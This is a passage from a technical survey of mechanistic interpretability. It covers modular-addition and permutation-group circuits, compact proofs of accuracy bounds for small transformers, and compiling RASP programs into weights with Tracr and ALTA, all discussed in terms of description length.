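Their experiments covered MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including the clock and pizza designs. They could replace the inputs to first-layer neurons with simple cosines of a and b without losing accuracy, across a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus in all three kinds of network. Modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, networks learned the matching frequencies more often than others. These results are good evidence of a shared structure, but the abstract algorithm does not specify how a network combines its cosines, so a clock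 and a pizza can both fit it and still produce different logits.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined trained clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, plotting the inputs to the MLP neurons at a single frequency. If attention had already added the angles, the points from the clock network should form a ring. In both networks, the points formed the filled disc expected of the pizza, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variance. This counts against the clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it, but does not explain the differences they measured in the logits and gradients. The two kinds of network may therefore share their first steps and diverge later.

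### How single neurons add up to an answer

He and colleagues give an end-to-end account for simpler networks, with one hidden layer and no attention. In their theory each neuron squares its input. A neuron with phase φ then contributes to the score of answer c in proportion to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)].

Only the first wave in the brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and cancel out when the phases at each frequency are evenly spread. This leaves the pizza algorithm's score, with a square in place of the absolute value.

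Multiplying out that score gives ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c)), so the network also raises the scores of 2a and 2b. If it uses all frequencies equally, the waves cancel almost completely for every other wrong answer. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer, 11, gets a logit of 10.5 (up to a common scale), while 6 (2a) and 16 (2b) get 4.75 and every other answer gets −1.

The account also explains why, within each neuron, the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned comes to dominate. A frequency grows faster when its input and output phases match well, and training improves the match, so an early advantage keeps growing.

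The exact choice of nonlinear function is fairly unimportant. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with the cube or no nonlinearity at all. The replacements that worked give the same output for x and −x. ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel across neurons, leaving the part that also treats x and −x alike.

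### Beyond addition: combining permutations

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, where one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another group is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five items. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one algorithm for all finite groups, with the clock as a special case. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The basic ones, which do not split into smaller representations, are called irreducible. The algorithm has three steps:

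1. The embeddings convert a and b into their matrices.
2. The MLP layer multiplies the two matrices.
3. The output weights multiply the result by the inverse of c's matrix and add up the diagonal entries, a sum known as the trace.

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so the right answer gets the highest score. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, one set for each frequency, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock's score.

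In a network with 128 neurons trained on S5, the group of rearrangements of five items, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The "sign" representation assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the standard matrix product from the neurons raised the loss from 2.4 × 10^-6 to 7.55, where uniform guessing gives 4.79. Across 50 random starts, networks differed in which representations they used and how many.

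In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the simple case of the sign of a rearrangement. In their account, most neurons test where items end up, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves an item from place 5 to place 1.

Suppose the first rearrangement moves the item in place 5 to place i, and the second moves whatever is in place j to place 1. The item reaches place 1 exactly when i = j. In an example from Stander and colleagues, a neuron adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for j = 1 to 5, and subtracts the same values for i. The total is zero only when i = j. If i = 2 and j = 1, the total is 4 − 2 = 2. The neuron is then active, so the network can rule out every answer that moves an item from 5 to 1. Negative totals leave the neuron inactive,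 so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. The rearrangements that make a given move form a coset, and checking the 25 possible moves is enough to identify any rearrangement.

Removing the neurons that did not follow a coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Replacing the neurons' activation function with the absolute value, so that each neuron responds the same way to positive and negative totals, cut the average loss from 2 × 10^-6 to 4 × 10^-13. Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

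Comparing logits cannot settle this dispute. In the standard representation, the trace for a rearrangement is the number of items it leaves in place, minus one. Step 3 therefore scores c by how many items c and the right answer put in the same place. Counting shared cosets gives the same score.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that fits both sets of observations. The matrices of the standard representation of S5 permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. Each neuron's values come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Networks learn the standard representation more often than another representation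 with matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues explain that the other representation's matrices permute at least ten vectors, so a complete circuit would need at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and got results in the same direction. Those interventions are therefore weak evidence for the coset account. The unified account is also limited, since Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained on S5.

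More recent theory supports part of this picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that in a simplified network trained on the full table of any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, where that differs). It is harder to predict which representations a particular network will use, and according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers discover this only after training.

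### What the choice of program does to the length

These disputes about how the network works don't affect the length of a program that only has to reproduce its answers. The program `(a+b)%59` takes 64 bits whether the network uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or something else. For S5, `[a[i]for i in b]` combines two rearrangements in 16 characters, or 128 bits. The table of all 14,400 answers takes about 99,500 bits. A network with 128 neurons has about 46,000 weights even after its embeddings and hidden layer are merged, and these take about 1.5 million bits.

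The right formula can save many bits when encoding the logits. In Python, the pizza formula's extra factor, `abs(cos(pi*k*(a-b)/59))*`, takes 24 characters, or 192 bits. For one circle of the constant-attention network, it raises the explained variance from 75.4% to 99.2%. Under the standard code for normally distributed errors, this saves about 2.5 bits on each of the 205,379 logits, or roughly 500,000 bits in total. For a network whose logits followed the clock formula, the same factor would add 192 bits and worsen the fit.

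The matrix and coset accounts of S5 lead to the same scores, so a description of the mechanism must also specify the intermediate steps. Testing those steps by intervention may still leave several possible mechanisms. In the experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states under intervention.

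On open-ended tasks, the choice of program can also affect the answers. The two parity transformers, for example, gave the same answers on their training data but different answers beyond it. *Math for AI safety* points out that such differences depend on which algorithm training happens to find.

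## Proof length as a test of how much a description compresses

A recovered program can explain most of a network but leave part of it as an unexplained table. In the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, for example, the formulas for 433 neurons came from fitting the neurons' activity, so they describe the MLP's output but not how its weights produce it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that exposes such gaps. The test is to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy using the description, and count the arithmetic operations the proof needs.

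Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation that takes the weights and returns a number, and the second is an argument that this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy. The argument is short and holds for any weights, so nearly all of the proof's length is the record of the computation.

Two proofs require no understanding of the network. A lower bound of zero on accuracy is always valid and takes no computation, but it is vacuous. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Any proof in between has to skip inputs, which is safe only if the description explains why the skipped inputs behave like the checked ones. The proof must assume that any part of the network left unexplained lowers accuracy as much as possible. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses the tightness of the bound to measure an explanation's accuracy,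 and the brevity of the proof to measure its simplicity.

### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained transformers to output the largest of k numbers between 0 and 63, with k = 4 in the main experiment. Each network has a single attention head, no MLP layer and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. The team trained 151 such networks from different random starts. Their average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

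Such a network has 8,320 weights, or 266,240 bits. A table of answers for all 64^4 = 16.8 million possible sequences takes about 101 million bits, so the weights are far shorter than the table, unlike in modular addition. The program `max(t)` takes 48 bits and matches a network of average accuracy on 99.92% of sequences. To reproduce the network exactly, it also needs a list of the roughly 13,400 sequences the network gets wrong, which takes about 238,000 bits. The program and list together are only about 11% shorter than the weights.

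The head attends to large numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one increases its attention score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its share of attention by 3.44. The score hardly depends on the number in the last position, where the network gives its answer, or on the order of the sequence. The copying works for numbers above about 6, and only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of smaller ones.

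In the sequence 12, 50, 49, 30, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50, about 23% to 49, and almost none to the others. Copying a number raises its logit by about 21.7 relative to the average alternative, so the logit for 50 is about 11.9 higher than the logit for 49. In the sequence 49, 49, 50, 49, the three 49s together get 47% of the attention, and the gap shrinks to about 1.5. The direct path, which carries the last token to the logits without passing through the head, has entries of about 2.5, which is enough to reverse the answer in the worst case.

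### Cheaper proofs

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The computation it needs grows as v^(k+1) × k × d, where v is the vocabulary size, k is the sequence length and d is the dimension of the residual stream. Since v is 64 here, each extra number in the sequence multiplies the computation by more than 64.

The next proof relies on attention being a weighted average. Whether a particular wrong answer scores higher than the right one depends on a sum with one term for each token. With the largest token and the last token fixed, one of the remaining tokens favors the wrong answer most, and replacing the others with copies of it can only shift the result further toward that answer. So if the network is right on all such simplified sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original. There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 choices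 of three numbers, and the computation required grows as v^3 × k^2.

Shorter proofs can't check every triple. Because small numbers get little attention, these proofs take the worst case over all sufficiently small numbers at once. If another number is too close to the maximum, the proof counts the sequence as an error. This greatly lowers the accuracy it can guarantee, since 6.1% of all sequences contain a number exactly one below the maximum, and 11.9% contain a number one or two below it.

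Taking worst cases separately also loses accuracy. Suppose a logit difference is the sum of two parts that depend on y. The first part is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and the second is the reverse. The sum is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the second part's average for each y into the first part before taking minimums. In the table, this "regrouping" doubles the bound.

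| Proof | Growth in cost | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)kd | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| All triples | v^3k^2 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Pairs only, with regrouping | v^2k^2 + v^2d | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Pairs only, without regrouping | v^2k^2 + v^2d | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Pairs, simplified attention scores | v^2k^2 + vd^2 + v^2d | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

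The proved accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. Going from brute force to triples cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts the work by only another factor of 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 points. At about 250 operations per weight, little work is left to cut, because any proof has to read the weights at least once.

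The advantage over brute force grows quickly with k. Gross and colleagues checked this on 604 more networks, all with longer sequences. The first row gives the original networks for comparison:

| Numbers in the sequence | Brute-force operations | Operations for triples | Bound from triples | Bound from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 70.5% |
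| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the proof from triples takes under two minutes.

### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the first table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much of the network a proof treats as a black box. It is the number of free values needed to specify the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so each of the 64^4 sequences could have any 64 logits, giving 64^5 = 2^30 free values. The proof from triples uses five matrices that describe how tokens and positions affect attention and logits. Together they have 12,800 entries, close to the reported 2^14.

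That is more than the network's 8,320 weights, because the proof treats all the entries of the five matrices as if they could vary freely, even though the matrices are products of smaller ones. Even the proof with the simplified attention scores leaves about 4,000 values unexplained, half the number of weights. Many of these are in the copying part of the head, which Gross and colleagues could not bound without multiplying out its matrices. The program `max(t)` has no free values, so a network's answers can have a very short description even when the account of its weights is rather incomplete.

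Across the 102 proof strategies tested, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions and to give looser bounds. More compression tends to loosen the bound because a simplification usually discards something the network uses. For proofs of the same type, though, the bound was tighter on networks that fitted the simplification better. For one type, a measure of this fit explained 41% of the variation in the bound.

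### Why small errors spoil short proofs

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product is almost entirely a single pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the number. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so replacing the product with it causes little error. Simplifying each of the four matrices first would take even less compute, but the proof would then have to allow for the worst way in which their four errors could combine. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy bound vacuous.

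For example, suppose the four error matrices contain only +1 and −1, chosen by coin tosses. Each entry of their product is then a sum of 32^3 = 32,768 terms, most of which cancel, so its typical size is about 181. Without checking the signs, one can only prove that its size is at most 32,768. Checking them means multiplying out the matrices, which the proof was supposed to avoid.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could follow a simple program closely without any short proof that it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work, is therefore pursuing a less strict standard. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes mathematical explanations that don't have to be proofs, which could allow for errors of typical size instead of the worst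 possible size.

### Choosing between rival explanations

Proofs can help settle disputes like the one over networks that combine permutations. Wu and colleagues turned both their own account and the coset account into proofs for their 100 networks trained on S5. For each account, they build an idealized network that follows it exactly and find the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. They then bound how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

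In the paper's own account, the idealized network treats all inputs alike, so running it once gives the margin for every input. The proof based on this account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network.

For about half of the networks, the proof based on Wu and colleagues' own account failed too. Many of these networks didn't match the account, for example because they lacked some of the neurons that a complete circuit needs. Wu and colleagues discovered from the failed proofs that they didn't understand these networks. But a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, much weaker than the evidence a tight bound gives in its favour, because the person writing the proof may have been too pessimistic at some step.

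### The MLP as a sum of rectangles

The maximum-finding network has no MLP, and the MLP is the hardest part of a modular addition network to explain. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains what the MLP does in transformers that add modulo 59 with constant attention. These networks use the pizza algorithm, which averages the positions of the inputs a and b on a circle and then doubles the resulting angle. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on all inputs.

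Each neuron mainly uses one frequency k. With w = 2πk/59, its input is a wave in a plus the same wave in b, both with the same phase φ:

cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2+φ).

The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) is the same for all neurons at this frequency, so it only scales their combined output. Take it as positive for now. The neuron applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds the result to the logit of each answer c with a weight proportional to cos(wc+2φ). Its contribution is therefore proportional to

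ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2+φ)] × cos(wc+2φ).

If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, their sum would be the integral of this expression over φ from −π to π. Four steps give its value:

1. Let θ = φ + w(a+b)/2 and u = w(a+b−c). The expression becomes ReLU[cos θ] cos(2θ−u). The integral still covers one full turn, so the shift doesn't change it.
2. ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, leaving θ between −π/2 and π/2.
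3. Expand cos(2θ−u) as cos 2θ cos u + sin 2θ sin u. The second term contributes nothing, because cos θ sin 2θ takes opposite values at θ and −θ.
4. The integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2 is 2/3, so the result is (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is largest when c is the right answer. If cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, ReLU keeps the other half of the circle, but the integral is the same because cos 2θ repeats every half turn. Restoring the common factor gives the pizza score, |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)), up to a constant.

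A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where it samples the curve, its output there gives the height, and the size of its weights gives the width. Surprisingly few rectangles give a close approximation. For the right answer, the exact area is 0.667, while 8 evenly spaced rectangles give 0.785, 16 give 0.693 and 32 give 0.673. The network has 512 neurons for four frequencies, or about 128 per frequency.

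The weights fit this account well. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, one frequency explains over 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs, and over 98% in their output weights. At frequency 12, the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase (R² above 0.99), and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

They trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons were exceptions. The phase doubling was less consistent. Its R² was above 0.9 at all main frequencies in 78 of those 100 networks. Still, for 82% of the frequencies in these 100 networks, the sum over neurons was within 0.1 of the integral, which has an average size of 0.85.

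Yip and colleagues proved a bound using the fact that the curve's slope is never more than 2. At a distance x from the sampled point, a rectangle's height is therefore wrong by at most 2x. Adding up these errors takes one pass through the neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c. Brute force would require evaluating all 512 neurons on each of the 3,481 pairs.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
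|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, relative to the integral | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved limit on the error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

A limit below 100% shows that the integral is better than no description. But the limits are about 11 to 16 times the actual errors, for much the same reason as in the maximum-finding network. Rectangles that are too high in one place largely cancel those that are too low in another, and Yip and colleagues found no way to account for this with little computation.

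### What the neat formula leaves out

The proved bounds for the addition network leave out the skip connection around the MLP, the MLP's biases and the half of ReLU that the integral does not use. So, unlike for maximum-finding, there is not yet a guarantee for the whole network's accuracy.

The missing half of ReLU, x/2, cancels out across neurons that have a single frequency, but real neurons also contain a weaker wave, usually at twice their main frequency. This wave acts through x/2 to supply the same correction for nearly opposite numbers as the companion circles that Zhong and colleagues found. As a result, the pizza formula explains only 86% of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula explains 98%. For the other half of ReLU, |x|/2, the pizza formula explains 99% and the clock formula 85%.

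The integral also replaces the neurons' individual phases and widths with a smooth average. Recording each neuron's phase and width takes two numbers, plus two bits to pick its frequency, for a total of about 34,000 bits at 32 bits per number. That is less than the 1.9 million bits in the weight tables they replace, from tokens to neurons and from neurons to answers, but still more than the 20,477 bits needed for a table of all the answers.

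A later experiment got below that threshold. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons and no attention to add modulo 97. He replaced all the weights with ideal cosines, keeping one frequency and three phases for each neuron. Average accuracy on unseen pairs was 99.96%, compared with 99.98% for the original networks, though the replacement did not preserve the exact logits. This description takes about 26,000 bits, while the weights take 2.4 million and the table of answers 62,000.

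The input weights the networks learned are actually closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, than to cosines. To see whether the shape matters, Swaroop also built networks from scratch with random phases. With 128 neurons, square input waves gave 79.7% accuracy and cosines 74.8%, so some of the learned weights' deviation from a cosine helps the network add. The particular phases matter too. With 256 neurons, networks with cosine waves and random phases reached 97.9% accuracy, making about fifty times as many errors as those with phases taken from trained networks.

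Random phases also work if there are enough neurons. The cosine construction reached 99.99% accuracy with 512 neurons, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the chance of a correct answer in a very similar construction tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. A short script and a random seed can therefore generate all the weights of a network that adds almost perfectly. Trained networks may need longer descriptions partly because training adjusts each neuron individually, which lets them use fewer neurons.

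### Proofs for larger networks

People wrote all of these proofs by hand for one kind of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activity in many layers as a combination of a few recognizable features. The proof bounds the error layer by layer. If a layer can magnify differences by a factor of up to K, the error after it is at most K times the error before it, plus any new error the layer introduces. With K = 2, ten layers could magnify an early error 1,024 times. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for single MLP layers but only vacuous ones for the whole model.

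Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved guarantees only for inputs near a given sentence. They studied GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the simpler networks that researchers train to stand in for its layers. For a region that covers versions of the sentence with synonyms swapped in, they proved limits on how far each stand-in can depart from the real layer. These limits grew in later layers. The largest differences they actually found grew too, so the increase wasn't only due to loose proofs. Retraining one stand-in to make it easier to verify cut the proved limit by about 90%. The limits apply to one layer at a time because verification methods can't yet follow such a region through the whole model.

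## Compiling RASP programs into weights with Tracr

In most of the cases so far, researchers started from a trained network and had to discover its program. When they compile a program into weights, they start from the program, so they know what the weights compute. The best-known compiler for transformers is Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which compiles programs written in a small language called RASP.

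### The RASP language

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, comes from *Thinking Like Transformers* by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021). A RASP program starts with two sequences. For the input `xacx`, `tokens` is x, a, c, x and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3. The program builds new sequences of the same length from these, using operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer:

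- **Elementwise operations** act on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. On this input, `tokens == "x"` gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
- **Select** compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, like the queries and keys of an attention head. `select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- **Aggregate** averages a sequence over the marked positions, as an attention head does with its values. Averaging 1, 0, 0, 1 over the positions marked above gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

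Together, these make a program for the running fraction of x's in a sequence:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each aggregate operation needs an attention head in a later layer than its inputs, so a reader can work out from a program how many layers and heads are enough to run it. Weiss and colleagues described this layout but left the weights to later work.

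### From three lines to 910 weights

Tracr fills in the weights. Lindner and colleagues use the program above as their main example, with a vocabulary of a, b, c and x. The compiler takes six steps:

1. **Draw a graph of the program.** `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and the selector `prevs`.
2. **List the values each variable can take.** This is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. Here `indices` runs from 0 to 4, and `is_x` is 0 or 1.
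3. **Translate each operation by itself.** `is_x` becomes an MLP block. The select and the aggregate together become one attention head.
4. **Assign the blocks to layers.** The head needs `is_x`, so it must come after the MLP. Tracr's transformers always alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the first attention layer and the last MLP layer have nothing to do.
5. **Lay out the residual stream.** Every variable gets directions of its own.
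6. **Write out the matrices.** Tracr splits each head into its query, key, value and output matrices and pads them with zeros to a standard shape.

The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the input. Six are for the token (the four letters, a marker for the beginning of the sequence and a padding symbol), five are for the position, and one, called `one`, always contains 1. The last two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input `xacx`, with the marker in front, the stream fills up as follows:

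| | marker | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position direction set to 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x`, after the first MLP layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention layer | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The MLP needs only one neuron, which reads the direction for the letter x and writes to `is_x`. In the attention head, the query matrix copies the five position directions and `one` into a vector of six numbers. The key matrix gives position j a score of 100 with every query from position j or later, and 0 with earlier queries. That takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 entries. One more entry gives the marker a score of 50 with every query.

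For the final x, the four letters score 100 each and the marker scores 50. Attention shares are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so each letter gets a quarter and the marker gets about 5 × 10^-23. The head averages `is_x` over the four letters and writes 1/2. If a selector picked no positions, the marker's 50 would be the highest score, and the head would attend to the marker because attention shares must sum to one.

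Laid out in this way, with six-number vectors in each head, the whole network has 910 weights:

| Part of the network | Weights | Non-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Token table (6 × 14) | 84 | 12 |
| Position table (6 × 14) | 84 | 5 |
| First attention layer (unused) | 336 | 0 |
| First MLP layer | 28 | 2 |
| Second attention layer | 336 | 24 |
| Second MLP layer (unused) | 28 | 0 |
| Output matrix (14 × 1) | 14 | 1 |
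| **Total** | **910** | **44** |

At 32 bits each, the weights take 29,120 bits. Written on one line, the program `aggregate(select(indices,indices,<=),tokens=="x")` has 49 characters, or 392 bits. A table of answers takes about 4,700 bits, because there are 1,364 sequences of one to five letters and the running fraction at the end of each is one of 11 values. The weights are about 74 times as long as the program and six times as long as the table.

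Nearly all of this gap comes from zeros. Specifying which 44 of the 910 weights are non-zero takes 250 bits. Those 44 weights have only three distinct values, so stating the values and where each one goes takes another 166 bits. The total, 416 bits, is about the size of the program.

### How large the gap is depends on the compiler

The same program can be compiled into a network with almost any number of weights. With 50 letters and 100 positions, the residual stream needs 155 dimensions and the network has 149,730 weights, or 4.8 million bits, while the program stays at 392 bits. Adding another unused attention layer and MLP layer to the original network adds 364 zeros, or 11,648 bits, without changing what it computes, and this can be repeated any number of times.

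So compilation shows that weights can be far longer than a program with the same behaviour, but the difference in length depends mostly on how the compiler arranges its variables and how much padding it adds, rather than on the task.

Tracr's source code, the RASP program, the vocabulary and the maximum length together determine every compiled weight. The compiled weights therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, up to the fixed length of the compiler. By contrast, the short program for the trained addition network's answers gave almost no information about the network's individual weights.

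Larger compiled networks also take up far more bits than their source programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected and compiled 121 RASP programs in *TracrBench*. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. The largest network has 2.7 million weights, or 86 million bits. Even if each of the 43 function calls took 50 characters, the longest program would be only about 17,000 bits.

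### What Tracr changes in RASP

Some RASP programs have no direct translation into attention heads, so Tracr restricts the language, mainly by not letting programs combine selectors with "and" or "or". In RASP, a program can select all positions that hold the same letter as the current position or come before it, but an attention head would have to express this by adding two scores.

Suppose each selector adds 1 to the score of each position it selects. This works for "and", because positions chosen by both selectors score 2, the others score at most 1, and the marker can be given a score of 1.5 to separate them. It fails for "or", because all positions chosen by either selector should get equal attention, but those chosen by both score 2 and those chosen by only one score 1. Tracr multiplies scores by 100 to make attention sharp, so a position that scores 2 would get e^100 times as much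 attention as one that scores 1. Lindner and colleagues prove that when the two selectors use separate variables, no other attention matrix solves this problem either, except in special cases.

A programmer can work around this by combining variables into pairs and then selecting on the pairs, but the stream then needs a direction for every possible pair. Two variables with ten values each take 20 directions separately and 100 as pairs. Sorting has a workaround that needs fewer directions. The original RASP program for sorting uses "or" to put equal items in order, while the Tracr version adds a small amount to each item depending on its position, so that no two items are equal.

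Tracr also requires the beginning marker, and the programmer must label each variable as categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one direction for each value it can take, with a 1 in the current value's direction and 0 in the others. A numerical variable has a single direction, which stores its value as a number. Queries and keys must be categorical, while averages such as `frac_prevs` are naturally numerical.

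The marker also lets a transformer count. An attention head averages over the positions it attends to, which loses the number of positions. To implement RASP's counting operation, `selector_width`, Tracr makes the head attend to the marker as well as to the selected positions. If w positions are selected, the marker gets 1/(1 + w) of the attention, and an MLP recovers w from that share. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023) works through this for a program that counts how often each letter occurs in "hello". At each l, the head attends to two l's and the marker, so the marker's share is 1/3 and the count is 2. At h, the share is 1/2 and the count is 1.

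Even under these restrictions, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had programmed in RASP, including sorting and checking whether brackets balance. They rewrote a few of the programs first.

### Separate directions, and what happens without them

Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream and reserves them in every layer, even in layers that don't use them. This guarantees that no block can overwrite another block's results. It also makes the network easy to read, because each dimension of the stream has a label. However, it makes the stream much wider than the task needs.

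Trained networks are thought to store more variables than they have dimensions by letting the variables' directions overlap, which is called superposition. To study this in compiled networks, Lindner and colleagues added a matrix that compresses the 14-dimensional stream into fewer dimensions. The matrix's transpose expands the stream again whenever a layer reads from it. They trained only this matrix, both to give the right outputs and to keep each layer's output close to the original.

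The running-fraction network worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. In a version with eight, the directions for the letter x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` stayed mostly separate, though those for the letter x and `is_x` partly overlapped because they carry nearly the same information. The directions for a, b and c disappeared, since the program doesn't distinguish between those letters. The position directions overlapped, which does little harm because each token has only one position.

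Compression shortens the list of weights but lengthens its shortest known description. All the matrices in the table above have one side of length 14. Reducing that side to six leaves 390 weights, or 12,480 bits at 32 bits each, which is less than half the original length. But these weights are no longer mostly zeros, and rebuilding them from the compiled weights also requires the 84 numbers of the trained matrix. Those numbers take 2,688 bits, so the shortest known description grows from 416 bits to about 3,100.

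Training also changed how the network carried out a program that sorts numbers. The compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each number's place in the sorted order. The compiled network stores this variable as a category, with one direction per place. The compressed network appeared to store it as a single number, even though the original weights were all frozen and training rewarded the network for following the program.

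### Loops and shared layers in ALTA

A RASP program with more steps generally needs more layers, and in Tracr each layer has its own weights. *ALTA* describes a language and compiler that build on RASP and Tracr but also allow loops. The compiler can produce weights for a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, so a loop needs no more weights to run a hundred times than to run once.

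This matters for inputs of any length. ALTA can compile programs for parity and addition that don't depend on input length into transformers that need no written intermediate steps. It can do the same for SCAN, a test in which a system translates simple commands into sequences of actions and must handle new combinations. Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to set the starting weights of the parity transformer with the 870-bit code.

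### What training finds instead

A compiled network shows that a transformer can run a program, but not that training would produce one that does. With the parity transformers, for example, training from a random start did not produce weights as compact as those reached from ALTA's starting weights.

When Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, they wrote programs for eight tasks, worked out how many layers and heads each program needed, and trained ordinary transformers of those sizes on examples. The best network for each task reached at least 99.5% accuracy, except on one task, where it reached 96%. The programs therefore predicted a sufficient size, and in several cases that size was also close to the minimum. For example, with one layer fewer than the program needs, average accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9% to 23.1%.

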